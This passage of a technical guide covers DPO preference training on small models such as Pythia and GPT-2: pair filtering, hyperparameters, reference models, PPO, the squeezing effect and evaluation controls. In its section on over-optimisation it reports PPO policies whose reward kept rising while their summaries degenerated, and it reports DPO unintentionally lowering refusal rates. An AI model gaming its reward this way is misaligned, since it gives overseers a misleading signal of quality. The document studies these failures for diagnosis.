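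They also tested it on the helpful and harmless dialogues with Pythia 2.8B. A quarter of the pairs were original, and the rest were samples from the SFT model, labelled by a large public reward model.

| Data | Method | Reward score | Win rate against the SFT model (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | DPO | 1.42 | 54.3% |
| Helpful | Filtered DPO | 1.94 | 62.8% |
| Harmless | DPO | 2.66 | 89.1% |
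| Harmless | Filtered DPO | 3.20 | 94.4% |

These are averages over three runs. The GPT-4o figures are better evidence than the reward scores, which come from the same model that labelled most of the pairs. Two people who compared the outputs blind also preferred filtered DPO, 66% of the time for helpfulness and 60% for harmlessness. Each percentage is based on 100 judgements of only 50 prompts, so the harmlessness result could be chance. A filtered run took 2.5 days on one A100, including an hour for the reward model, compared with 2.8 days for ordinary DPO, because later epochs had fewer pairs left.

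Morimura and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than the result. They show that, under certain assumptions, a small DPO update changes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses by similar amounts, so the probability of the more likely response changes more in absolute terms. They argue that the more likely response is usually the chosen one, but in UltraFeedback it often isn't. Liu and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Mistral 7B gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 43.5% of validation pairs, and in 49.5% after DPO at β = 0.1.

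With a small model, filtering takes little compute, so it is worth trying whenever the pairs come from sources of uneven quality. A single round of filtering before training would be simpler, but it is unclear how much of the benefit it would keep.

### One step of DPO

1. Load the SFT model twice, freeze one copy as the reference, and switch off dropout in both.
2. Take a batch of pairs and attach each response to its prompt. Run both models on both texts to get four log-probabilities per pair. Each is a sum over the response tokens, not an average.
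3. Subtract the reference's log-probability from the policy's for each response. The *margin* is β times the chosen response's log-ratio minus β times the rejected one's.
4. Average −log σ(margin) over the batch, compute the gradient for the policy only, and update its weights.

Here is one invented pair partway through training, with β = 0.1:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference | −40 | −38 |
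| Log-probability under the policy | −41 | −43 |
| Log-ratio | −1 | −5 |
| Implicit reward | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The margin is −0.1 − (−0.5) = 0.4, and the loss is −log σ(0.4) = 0.513, down from 0.693 at the start. The policy has improved by this measure, even though the chosen response is now only 37% as likely as it was under the reference model, because the rejected response has fallen much further, to 0.7% of its former probability. The chosen response is now 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one, the reverse of their ratio under the reference model.

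The gradient of the loss on one pair is

− β × σ(−margin) × [ ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) ]

The bracketed term is the direction that makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−margin) is the pair's weight, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.40 in this example. The weight falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2, so pairs gradually lose their influence as the policy learns them. A pair that the implicit reward ranks wrongly, with a margin of −2, has a weight of 0.88.

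When Rafailov and colleagues trained without this weight, the model could degenerate, presumably because the push against a rejected response then never weakens, however unlikely the response becomes. The main text of their paper gives the correct formula for the weight, but the appendix swaps the chosen and rejected responses, which would give the most influence to pairs the policy has already learned. The error does not affect code that computes the loss and leaves the gradient to automatic differentiation.

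The loss on every pair in the first batch should be 0.693, apart from rounding. If it isn't, dropout may be on, the two copies of the model may differ, or the stored reference log-probabilities may come from a different prompt layout.

### Published settings

| Study | Model and data | β | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B, dialogues | 0.1 | 1e-6 | 64 | – |
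| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-J 6B, Reddit summaries | 0.5 | 1e-6 | 64 | – |
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia 1B to 6.9B, Reddit summaries | 0.05 | 3e-6 | 64 | 1 |
| Morimura and colleagues | Pythia 160M, AlpacaFarm | 0.1 | 1e-6 | 64 | 8 |
| Morimura and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B, dialogues | 0.1 | 5e-6 | 64 | 4 |
| SmolLM2's developers | SmolLM2 1.7B, UltraFeedback | 0.5 | 1e-6 | 128 | 2 |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.005 | 1e-6 | 128 | 1 |

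One epoch over the 92,858 Reddit pairs takes Huang and colleagues about 1,450 steps. Rafailov and colleagues raise the learning rate from zero over the first 150 steps, which cover 9,600 pairs. They use the RMSprop optimiser, which keeps one running average per parameter instead of AdamW's two. This saves 4 bytes per parameter, which reduces the memory for DPO on Pythia 2.8B from about 50 GB to 39 GB, excluding activations.

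Learning rates in the preference stage are mostly low. SmolLM2's developers used a rate 300 times as high for SFT as for DPO, although the Pythia recipe uses 3e-6 for both. The rates also follow no clear rule across model sizes. Morimura and colleagues used 2e-7 for Pythia 1.4B, lower than their rates for both the smaller and the larger model.

#### What beta and the learning rate do

The learning rate controls the size of each weight update, while β determines how far the policy has to move before a pair loses its influence. A pair's weight falls to 0.12 when the difference between the two log-ratios reaches 4 at β = 0.5, 20 at β = 0.1, and 200 at β = 0.01.

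The gradient formula also contains β as a factor, but this hardly affects training speed with AdamW or RMSprop, because these optimisers divide the gradient by a running average of its own size, which cancels a constant factor. Runs with different values of β therefore start out almost the same and separate only once the weights of the pairs begin to fall. Short runs at a low learning rate may end before that point and show no difference between β values, even if longer runs would.

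Liu and colleagues varied β for three models trained on UltraFeedback. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no DPO | 7.6% | 8.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 9.4% | 4.8% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 10.5% | 5.9% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | degenerate text | 5.5% |

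For the two larger models, the best β is well below the usual 0.1 and close to values that do harm. Liu and colleagues see a similar trend for Qwen2 1.5B, but the differences in that column could be noise, because a win rate near 5% on 804 test prompts has a sampling error of roughly 0.8 points. The model did degenerate at β = 0.001, however.

Response length probably explains part of the benefit of a low β here. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so two long answers can have very different log-probabilities. Suppose the reference gives the rejected answer a log-probability 60 higher than the chosen one. The policy has to shift the difference by more than 60 to reverse the order. At β = 0.1, a shift of 60 gives a margin of 6 and a pair weight of only 0.0025, so training on that pair has practically stopped by that point. At β = 0.01, the margin is 0.6 and the weight is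 still 0.35. The rankings of the trained Mistral models fit this explanation. The policy gave the chosen answer the higher probability in 60.5% of validation pairs at β = 0.01, compared with 49.5% at β = 0.1. However, a policy can write better answers without reversing the order of stored pairs.

Summaries of 30 tokens have much smaller differences, so a higher β leaves enough room. Rafailov and colleagues used a higher β for summaries than for dialogues, but they did little tuning. Length can't explain all of the variation in β. SmolLM2's developers chose 0.5 for the long answers in UltraFeedback, while Huang and colleagues chose 0.05 for summaries to match their PPO runs.

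#### Choosing values for a new run

For GPT-2 or Pythia, β = 0.1, a learning rate of 1e-6, a batch size of 64 and one epoch make a sensible first run. From there, the search can follow Pan and colleagues, who fixed the learning rate, tried seven values of β, and then tried four more learning rates with each of the two best β values. This takes 15 runs instead of the 35 in a full grid. For both of their base models, the best β was 0.005, the lowest value they tried. An even lower value might have been better, so it is worth extending the range when the best setting lies at its edge.

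Training for more epochs is risky because each stored pair has a fixed label, so its loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. Liu and colleagues trained for three epochs but kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on validation pairs. Saving several checkpoints also makes it possible to choose one by the quality of its sampled responses.

### A different reference model

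The reference does not have to be a copy of the SFT model. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models in its place and tuned β separately for each combination:

| Model being trained | Its own SFT copy as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.3% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 10.5% | 7.9% | 11.2% |

A stronger reference model helped Mistral when both came from the same base model, and it helped Tulu 2, which is built on Llama 2, when the reference came from the Llama family. Otherwise it made the result worse, and Tulu 2 with the Mistral reference ended up below its starting point of 8.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the model being trained. Four combinations are weak evidence, and the resemblance is loose in one case, since Llama 3 70B is ten times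 the size of Tulu 2 and uses a different tokeniser. The practical gain is also doubtful, because the Mistral reference scores 20.6% by itself, slightly more than the model trained with it.

Pan and colleagues get a better reference model without using an outside model. They first train the SFT model with DPO or with SimPO, a variant that has no reference model. Then they go back to the original SFT model and train it on the same pairs, using the model from the first run as the frozen reference. They call this second run Pre-DPO.

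In this setup, the pairs no longer start with equal weights. The weight of a pair is

σ( β log [π_ref(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] − β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x)] )

If the trained policy from the worked example becomes the new reference, the log ratio for the same pair is +2 under the new reference and −2 under the SFT model, so the starting weight is σ(0.4) = 0.60. If the first run had moved the wrong way on this pair and ended at −6, the starting weight would be 0.40. Pairs that the first run learned therefore count for more than pairs that it failed, perhaps because of a wrong label, to learn.

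| Model | DPO | Two epochs of DPO | Pre-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base model after SFT | 10.5% | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3% | 35.2% | 39.3% |

These are again length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Pre-DPO takes two training runs, and the two-epoch column shows that extra training alone did not produce the gain. The average improvement across all settings, including those with 7-billion-parameter models, was 2.5 points.

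A lower effective β is another possible explanation. If both runs learned the reward perfectly, the first would multiply the SFT probabilities by exp(r/β₁) and the second by a further exp(r/β₂). A single DPO run with 1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂ would have the same optimum. For Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, both values were 0.05, which is equivalent to a single run at 0.025. Pan and colleagues tried 0.01 and 0.05 for ordinary DPO but nothing in between, so their search makes this explanation unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

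Liu and colleagues tried a DPO-trained reference on Mistral 7B and gained only half a point, with β = 1. The other four values of β gave results below the reference. The SFT model is therefore still the right default reference for a small study. A larger Pythia after the same SFT would be an interesting alternative reference for a smaller Pythia, since the two share their pretraining text and tokeniser.

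### The PPO route

PPO starts from the same SFT model and pairs but also needs a reward model, a value model and a way to generate text during training. Huang and colleagues train the reward model on the pairs for one epoch. The value model starts as a copy of the reward model and estimates the final reward of an unfinished summary.

In each round, the policy writes summaries for 512 posts at a sampling temperature of 0.7. Each summary receives the reward model's score at its last token, and a KL penalty applies to every token that the policy made more likely than the SFT model did. PPO compares the total with the value model's estimate and raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected. It goes over each batch four times. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than about 20% from what it was when the policy wrote the summary. The full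 run produces a million summaries, so each of the 116,722 posts is used eight or nine times.

All this depends on the reward model, and a small one may be poor. The 1-billion-parameter reward model agreed with the human label on 63% of validation pairs. It agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance, whereas the 2.8-billion-parameter model did so 73% of the time. Two of the PPO runs at 1 billion parameters ended with models whose summaries GPT-3.5 rarely preferred to the posters' own.

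A separate reward model seems to learn more than DPO from the same pairs. Huang and colleagues trained both on identical pairs in the same order, then used DPO's implicit reward to rank the validation pairs. The implicit reward was less accurate than the reward model at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds. They suspect DPO has the harder task, because it has to change the probabilities of many tokens to express a difference that a reward model can express in its output layer.

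Studies disagree on whether PPO can turn this advantage into better text. On the film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO could use the true classifier score. Xu and colleagues found that PPO did much better than DPO in safety experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model. The result probably depends heavily on how carefully each team tuned PPO.

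For a first study on GPT-2 or Pythia, DPO is the better choice. PPO is worth the extra work if a program can score any response, as in the film review task, because there is then no need to train a reward model or worry about its reliability. It also makes sense if the chosen responses vary widely in quality, or if there are many more prompts than labelled pairs, since PPO can train on prompts without labels. PPO also suits studies of reinforcement learning itself.

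*Best-of-N sampling* takes little compute and can test the reward model before PPO. The test draws 16 responses per prompt from the SFT model, keeps the one with the highest reward score, and has an independent judge compare it with a random sample. If the selected responses are no better, the reward model is not good enough for PPO. If they are much better, best-of-N may be enough for a small evaluation. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues found that the best of 128 responses performed about as well as DPO, but this required generating 128 responses to every prompt.

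## Signs that the preference stage is going wrong

A DPO run can go wrong while its loss falls smoothly, because the loss only measures how well the policy separates the chosen response from the rejected one in each training pair. Logging a few other quantities during training reveals most failures early and often helps identify the cause.

### Chosen and rejected responses both become less likely

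In the single-pair calculation earlier, the loss improved while the chosen response fell to 37% of its reference probability. Logging the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately, on a few hundred pairs set aside before training, shows whether this is happening throughout a run. Many training libraries instead log the implicit reward, which is the log-ratio multiplied by β. A chosen reward of −2 at β = 0.1 therefore means a log-ratio of −20. In a 100-token reply, this makes each token only about 18% less likely on average than under the reference model.

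In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked the likelihood of different responses on four sizes of Pythia, from 410M to 2.8B, and on small Qwen1.5 models. They trained on 5,000 pairs from either the helpful and harmless dialogues or UltraFeedback. During DPO, the chosen responses typically became a little more likely at first and then less likely, though their likelihood fell more slowly than that of the rejected ones. Responses that never appeared in training also became less likely, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen response, answers to other questions, and random English sentences. Since probabilities sum to 1, some other text must have become more likely.

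#### Where the probability goes

Let p_i be the softmax probability of next token i. When training makes token y less likely with step size s, it lowers the score of y by s(1 − p_y) and raises the score of every other token i by s × p_i. The other tokens that were already most likely therefore get the biggest increases.

Here is an invented example with four tokens. The step size is 2, far larger than in real training, to make the effect visible.

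| Next token | Peaked distribution | After lowering D | After lowering A | Flat distribution | After lowering D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 94.1% | 67.7% | 40% | 50.8% |
| B | 15% | 4.8% | 25.6% | 30% | 31.2% |
| C | 4% | 1.0% | 5.5% | 20% | 17.0% |
| D | 1% | 0.03% | 1.3% | 10% | 0.9% |

In the peaked distribution, lowering D removes less than one percentage point from D, yet A gains 14 points. Nearly all of that gain comes from B and C, which the update was not meant to lower. If B is the word a good response would use, the update has made it much less likely. Lowering A, which is already the most likely word, spreads probability over the alternatives instead.

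Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove that a single update of this kind always lowers the probability of its target token and raises that of the most likely other token. The effect on the remaining tokens is only a tendency, but it gets worse when the distribution is more peaked or the target was already unlikely.

DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which can cancel the effect. When both pushes act on the same next-token distribution, the s × p_i terms cancel and the scores of all other tokens stay the same. But the two responses share their preceding text only up to the first token where they differ. After that token, DPO lowers each token of the rejected response in a context where it raises no other token, and some of the change carries over to similar contexts.

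Ren and Sutherland checked where the probability had gone by summing the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response. This sum rose from −113 to −63 during eight epochs of DPO. It is easy to log because the forward pass already computes the scores. If it climbs steeply while the other log-probabilities fall, the policy is becoming more certain of what it already preferred, and it may start to repeat phrases.

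#### How the supervised stage affects it

SFT makes the model's predictions more peaked, and when it lasts long enough it also makes the rejected responses less likely. Both changes strengthen the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland compared zero, one and ten epochs of SFT on the dialogues and found that the log-probabilities fell faster during DPO after ten epochs than after one. A steep fall at the start of DPO is therefore a reason to try a shorter supervised stage.

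Their own remedy is to run SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that DPO no longer lowers the probability of text that is already unlikely under the model. They fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B for two epochs with and without the rejected responses, then ran the same DPO on both models. The table gives the share of about 1,000 comparisons in which a judge preferred the model whose SFT included the rejected responses.

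| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The model was slightly worse before DPO, as expected, and better afterwards. The sampling error is about 1.6 points, so the models are tied after two epochs in Claude's evaluation. The extended SFT also used twice as many training examples, which may explain part of the gain. This remedy requires only a longer SFT run with a small Pythia, so it is worth testing, but results on one Qwen model don't show that it works generally.

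The choice of pairs also matters. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, traces the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that are already very unlikely under the model. This complicates the earlier idea of using off-task text as rejected responses. Off-task text is likely under a base model, where lowering its probability is useful, but after SFT it becomes an easy negative. Sampling rejected responses from the SFT model avoids this problem because those responses are likely under that model.

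Switching to reinforcement learning may not remove the problem. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, which also lowers the probability of poor responses.

#### When the probability goes to the opposite answer

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, asked which responses become more probable when the chosen one becomes less so. They trained models to say whether they agreed with a statement, using one prompt per run and one-token answers. Each model had one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers before DPO. The figures show the largest fall in the chosen response's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

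| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen answer | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the chosen and rejected answers had opposite meanings, the probability shifted mainly to other spellings of the chosen answer, which is harmless, but when they had similar meanings, much of it shifted to the opposite answer. Base models without SFT gave similar results, so the supervised stage is not the only cause.

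The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Suppose, in an invented example, that the vectors have two coordinates, denial and emphasis:

| Token | Vector | Change in score per unit step | Before | After 2 units | After 4 units |
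|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 85% | 53% | 13% |
| Never | (1.5, 1) | −1.75 | 5% | 0.3% | about 0% |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | +0.5 | 10% | 46% | 87% |

Training moves the model in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (1, 0) − (1.5, 1) = (−0.5, −1). "Never" is the stronger denial, so moving away from it also moves the model away from denial in general. "No" keeps becoming more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" becomes more likely than either.

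For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure from the internal states. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's internal states along the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. The *CHES score* (centred hidden embedding similarity) is

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score means that the model's representations of the two responses are more similar. Computing it takes one forward pass over the data. In tests with OLMo 1B, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring subset of pairs and gained probability in the lowest-scoring subset. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the loss.

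The most worrying result is that DPO can reduce refusals even when refusing is the only goal of the training. Razin and colleagues had the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B write two responses to each unsafe prompt, and marked refusals as better. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusals less.

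The size of the damage depends on the training settings. A later replication with Gemma 2B, described below, found a drop of only 3.5 points.

Both sets of findings matter for building preference pairs. Sampling both responses from the SFT model avoids unlikely rejected responses, but it can easily produce two responses that say nearly the same thing. GPT-2 and Pythia base models have no trained refusals to lose, but the film review task has a similar weakness. When a classifier scores two enthusiastic continuations 0.97 and 0.90, the pair resembles preferring "No" to "Never", which is a second reason to drop near-ties.

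#### When the fall is harmless

A fall in the log-probability of one stored response may be harmless, because raising it is not the goal of training. A post has thousands of acceptable summaries, and a policy may well give one of them less probability because it now gives more to a better one. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often made models better at following instructions, which suggests that the fall is often benign in that setting.

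In the Pythia runs, ChatGPT's paraphrases of the chosen responses lost probability even faster than the chosen responses themselves, so the lost probability did not simply move to those paraphrases. The policy's own preferred wording could still be a good paraphrase, which can only be checked by reading its samples. If the chosen log-probability falls while an independent judge increasingly prefers the policy's samples, there is little reason to intervene. If the win rate falls too, or the samples contradict the chosen responses, the preference pairs or the training settings need to change.

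### Losses that protect the chosen response

Several methods change the training to keep chosen responses likely. One adds an SFT term. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) analyses two others.

DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. Cho and colleagues object that the loss still reaches its minimum when the probability of the rejected response falls to zero, whatever non-zero probability the chosen response has. Their alternative, Bounded DPO (BDPO), replaces the policy's probability of the rejected response with a mixture:

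π_mix(y⁻ | x) = λ π(y⁻ | x) + (1 − λ) π_ref(y⁻ | x)

The mixture cannot fall below (1 − λ) times the reference probability, so beyond a certain point, making the rejected response less likely barely reduces the loss. Reducing it further requires raising the probability of the chosen response.

The pair from the earlier calculation shows the difference. The chosen log-ratio is −1 and β is 0.1. All three losses start at 0.693.

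| Loss | Rejected log-ratio −5 | Rejected log-ratio −9 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.513 | 0.371 |
| DPOP, penalty weight 5 | 0.744 | 0.554 |
| BDPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.709 | 0.709 |

Both policies have a lower DPO loss than the SFT model. DPOP penalises the first, but the second offsets the penalty by lowering the probability of the rejected response further. Under BDPO, both have a higher loss than the SFT model.

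By the same reasoning, if the BDPO loss on a pair is no higher than at the start, the chosen response has kept at least 1 − λ of its reference probability, or half in this example. This guarantee applies to each pair separately, so in training on thousands of pairs, the average loss can fall while some chosen responses drop below the bound. Cho and colleagues compared the losses on a toy task with four prompts and four responses each, and then on real language models, where they report that BDPO did better than the alternatives.

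*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the DPO loss but changes how the optimiser uses it. Before each update, the paper's method, logits-SAM, shifts the output layer's weights a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This steers training away from regions where the loss changes sharply. According to the paper's theory, the squeezing effect grows fastest in those regions. Logits-SAM adds 2 to 3% to the training time for Pythia 2.8B.

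Luo and colleagues report that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) made the chosen responses more likely on GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B, and stopped the most favoured responses from becoming even more likely. Logits-SAM is a version that takes less compute than SAM, which shifts all the weights. The table gives win rates for logits-SAM on Pythia 2.8B against the SFT model and the chosen responses in the data, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

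| ρ | Dialogues, against SFT | Dialogues, against chosen | Summaries, against SFT | Summaries, against chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 70.5% | 56.4% | 84.2% | 34.8% |
| 0.00001 | 69.5% | 58.3% | 87.8% | 34.0% |
| 0.0001 | 72.3% | 60.5% | 89.6% | 36.6% |
| 0.001 | 68.5% | 59.5% | 84.3% | 29.9% |
| 0.01 | 65.5% | 56.3% | 81.6% | 29.3% |

Only ρ = 0.0001 beats ordinary DPO in all four columns. The method also benefited from a search over ρ, whereas the DPO baseline used a recommended β without further tuning. Luo and colleagues also report gains on Mistral 7B, such as an increase from 19.0% to 23.1% on Arena-Hard.

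They also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma 2B. Ordinary DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 77.0%, logits-SAM raised it to 81.4%, and logits-SAM combined with CHES filtering raised it to 93.2%. The test rates moved in the same direction, but the reported percentages correspond to only 65 test prompts. The starting model refused 47 of these. Logits-SAM alone raised that to 49, which could easily be chance, and the combination raised it to 57.

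For a small study, cleaning the preference pairs and shortening the supervised stage are better first steps than trying a new loss. Both changes are easier to explain, and the results can still be compared with ordinary DPO.

### The reward rises while the text gets worse

A policy is *over-optimised* when its training reward keeps rising but an independent judge rates its responses lower. This happened in two of the 1-billion-parameter PPO runs by Huang and colleagues, which reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. Their training reward was higher, so anyone choosing a model by that measure would have picked them, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the posters' own less than 20% of the time. The policies had started to write words without spaces between them, as in "girlfriendaskedaboutfeelings" (an invented example).

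The probable cause is the gap in the preference data described earlier. No pair contrasts a normal summary with one that lacks spaces, so the reward model never learned to score such text low. The KL penalty should have discouraged such text, but at β = 0.05 a divergence of 85 subtracts only 4.25 points from the reward. In the example at the start, the PPO summary scored 6.3 points higher than the SFT summary, so a penalty of this size can still leave a net gain.

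A high KL divergence is a warning sign, but it does not prove that the preference stage has failed. Song and colleagues measured a divergence of 69 for a DPO-trained Pythia 2.8B that still won 44% of its comparisons with reference summaries. To check whether quality has fallen, one can sample responses to the same 200 validation prompts at regular intervals and have a judge compare them with a fixed alternative. The reward model is unsuitable as the judge, as is any other model trained on the same comparisons, because it could share the reward model's errors. Simple statistics such as average word length would have caught the missing spaces without a judge.

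If the win rate peaks and then falls, the simplest fix is to keep the checkpoint from the peak. The next run can use a higher β, a lower learning rate or a larger reward model. It also helps to add the policy's faulty samples to the preference pairs as rejected responses and retrain the reward model.

DPO's implicit reward can be over-optimised in the same way. In the Qwen1.5-1.8B experiment with the extended SFT, Ren and Sutherland compared checkpoints after two, four and six epochs of DPO. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the four-epoch model beat the two-epoch model in 68.5% of comparisons and the six-epoch model in 63.2%. With Claude 3 Haiku as the judge, the figures were 55.2% and 53.2%. In their longer DPO runs, the gap between chosen and rejected responses was still growing after eight epochs, so tracking the loss or the gap would not have shown when to stop.

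The number of epochs needed to reach the peak depends on the size of the dataset. In four epochs over 5,000 pairs, the model sees 20,000 pairs, counting repeats, which is less than a quarter of one epoch over the Reddit pairs. Repeating a small set probably does more harm than training on the same number of fresh pairs, but it is still worth testing several checkpoints within the first epoch on a large dataset.

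### Responses grow longer or do not end

It is useful to log the median response length in tokens and the share of responses that end before the token limit, using the same prompts and sampling settings each time. The SFT model's values are the baseline.

If most responses already failed to end after SFT, the cause is almost certainly the end-of-text error in the loss mask. If they ended properly after SFT but stop doing so during DPO, repetition may be the cause. A policy that assigns very high probability to a few tokens can fall into a loop and never produce the end-of-text token. Ren and Sutherland found such degenerate responses after DPO whether or not SFT had included the rejected responses, but fewer when it had. Stopping earlier or raising β is the first thing to try.

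When responses end properly but keep getting longer as training continues, the cause is usually the preference pairs. If the chosen response has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 20, DPO makes the policy less likely to stop at the end of the rejected response and more likely to continue the chosen response through its 40th token before stopping. These effects roughly cancel across a dataset if the chosen response is shorter as often as it is longer, but if it is longer in most pairs, the policy learns to write longer responses in general. The median lengths of chosen and rejected responses in the Reddit pairs are nearly equal, but other datasets may be less balanced.

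Longer responses are sometimes better. In the opening example, the SFT summary left out the girlfriend, and including her took more words. One way to separate quality from length is to compare the policy with the SFT model only on prompts where their responses differ in length by less than, say, 10%. If the policy's advantage disappears on those prompts, it has mostly learned to write more.

One can then balance the data by dropping pairs until the longer response is chosen about half the time. Filtering by similarity can upset this balance. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with low CHES scores tend to have longer chosen responses. Keeping only those pairs would favour longer responses, so they filtered with a length-corrected version of the score.

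### Accuracy on held-out pairs stalls

*Pair accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. On held-out pairs, it usually rises early in training and then levels off, often well below 100%.

Noisy labels limit how high preference accuracy can go. When Stiennon and colleagues labelled the same summaries themselves, they agreed with each other 73% of the time. If two labellers each pick the generally preferred summary with probability q, independently, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this to 0.73 gives q = 0.84, so even a perfect judge would match only 84% of the labels. This assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which is the most favourable case. If some pairs are obvious and labellers choose at random on the others, the ceiling can be as low as 73%. A plateau at 65% may therefore be closer to the limit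 than it looks.

With 500 held-out pairs and a true accuracy of 65%, the standard error is about two points, so small differences in accuracy between checkpoints are not evidence of a real change.

The pattern across training and held-out pairs narrows down the cause:

- If both stay near 50%, the learning rate may be far too low, or a bug may have mixed up chosen and rejected responses. In the harmless dialogues, for example, some code might use the crowdworkers' original choice of the *more harmful* reply.
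- If training accuracy climbs towards 100% while held-out accuracy stands still, the policy is memorising pairs. Fewer epochs or more varied pairs may help.
- If both level off at a similar value, the labels may be noisy or the model too small to judge the difference.

Training an explicit reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model, helps separate these causes. In the Pythia runs by Huang and colleagues, DPO's implicit reward was always less accurate than the explicit reward model, so some gap is normal. If the reward model also levels off at 60%, changing the DPO settings will probably not help, and the money is better spent on cleaner labels. If it does much better, the pairs contain information that DPO is failing to use. The reward model can then label fresh samples from the policy, and DPO can continue on those.

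Changing the optimiser may also close part of the gap. On Mistral 7B, Luo and colleagues found that logits-SAM reached about the same training loss as ordinary DPO but higher accuracy on held-out pairs.

Pair accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a final model. It measures how the policy ranks stored responses, most of which it would never generate, and it stays high even if both responses in every pair become much less likely by the same factor. The model's own responses may also keep improving after accuracy levels off, so checkpoints should be chosen by comparing fresh samples.

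## Comparing one stage with two, and small models with larger ones

A judge may prefer a DPO model's samples to the SFT model's for reasons unrelated to learning from preferences. The DPO model has been trained for longer and on more data, and its hyperparameters have often been tuned more extensively. Published comparisons differ in how many of these explanations they rule out.

### A fair comparison

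The most useful control is *continued SFT*, which starts from the same SFT model as DPO and trains it further on the prompts and chosen responses from DPO's pairs. DPO also uses the rejected responses, so if it performs better, the contrast within the pairs probably helped. Without this control, DPO may perform better only because the supervised stage ended too early.

An epoch of DPO takes more compute than an epoch of SFT. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so if a forward pass on one response is 1 unit, SFT on that response takes 3. DPO on a pair takes 8, because each response takes 3 in the policy and 1 in the reference model. One epoch of DPO therefore takes as much compute as about 2.7 epochs of SFT on the chosen responses, or 2 epochs if the reference log-probabilities are already stored.

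The SFT baseline also needs as much tuning as the DPO model. If runs with identical settings vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 15 will score about 1.7 points above the average by luck alone. This gives a DPO model chosen from 15 runs an advantage over an SFT model trained once. The remedy is to choose settings on validation prompts, retrain with the best settings and new seeds, and score the result on fresh prompts.

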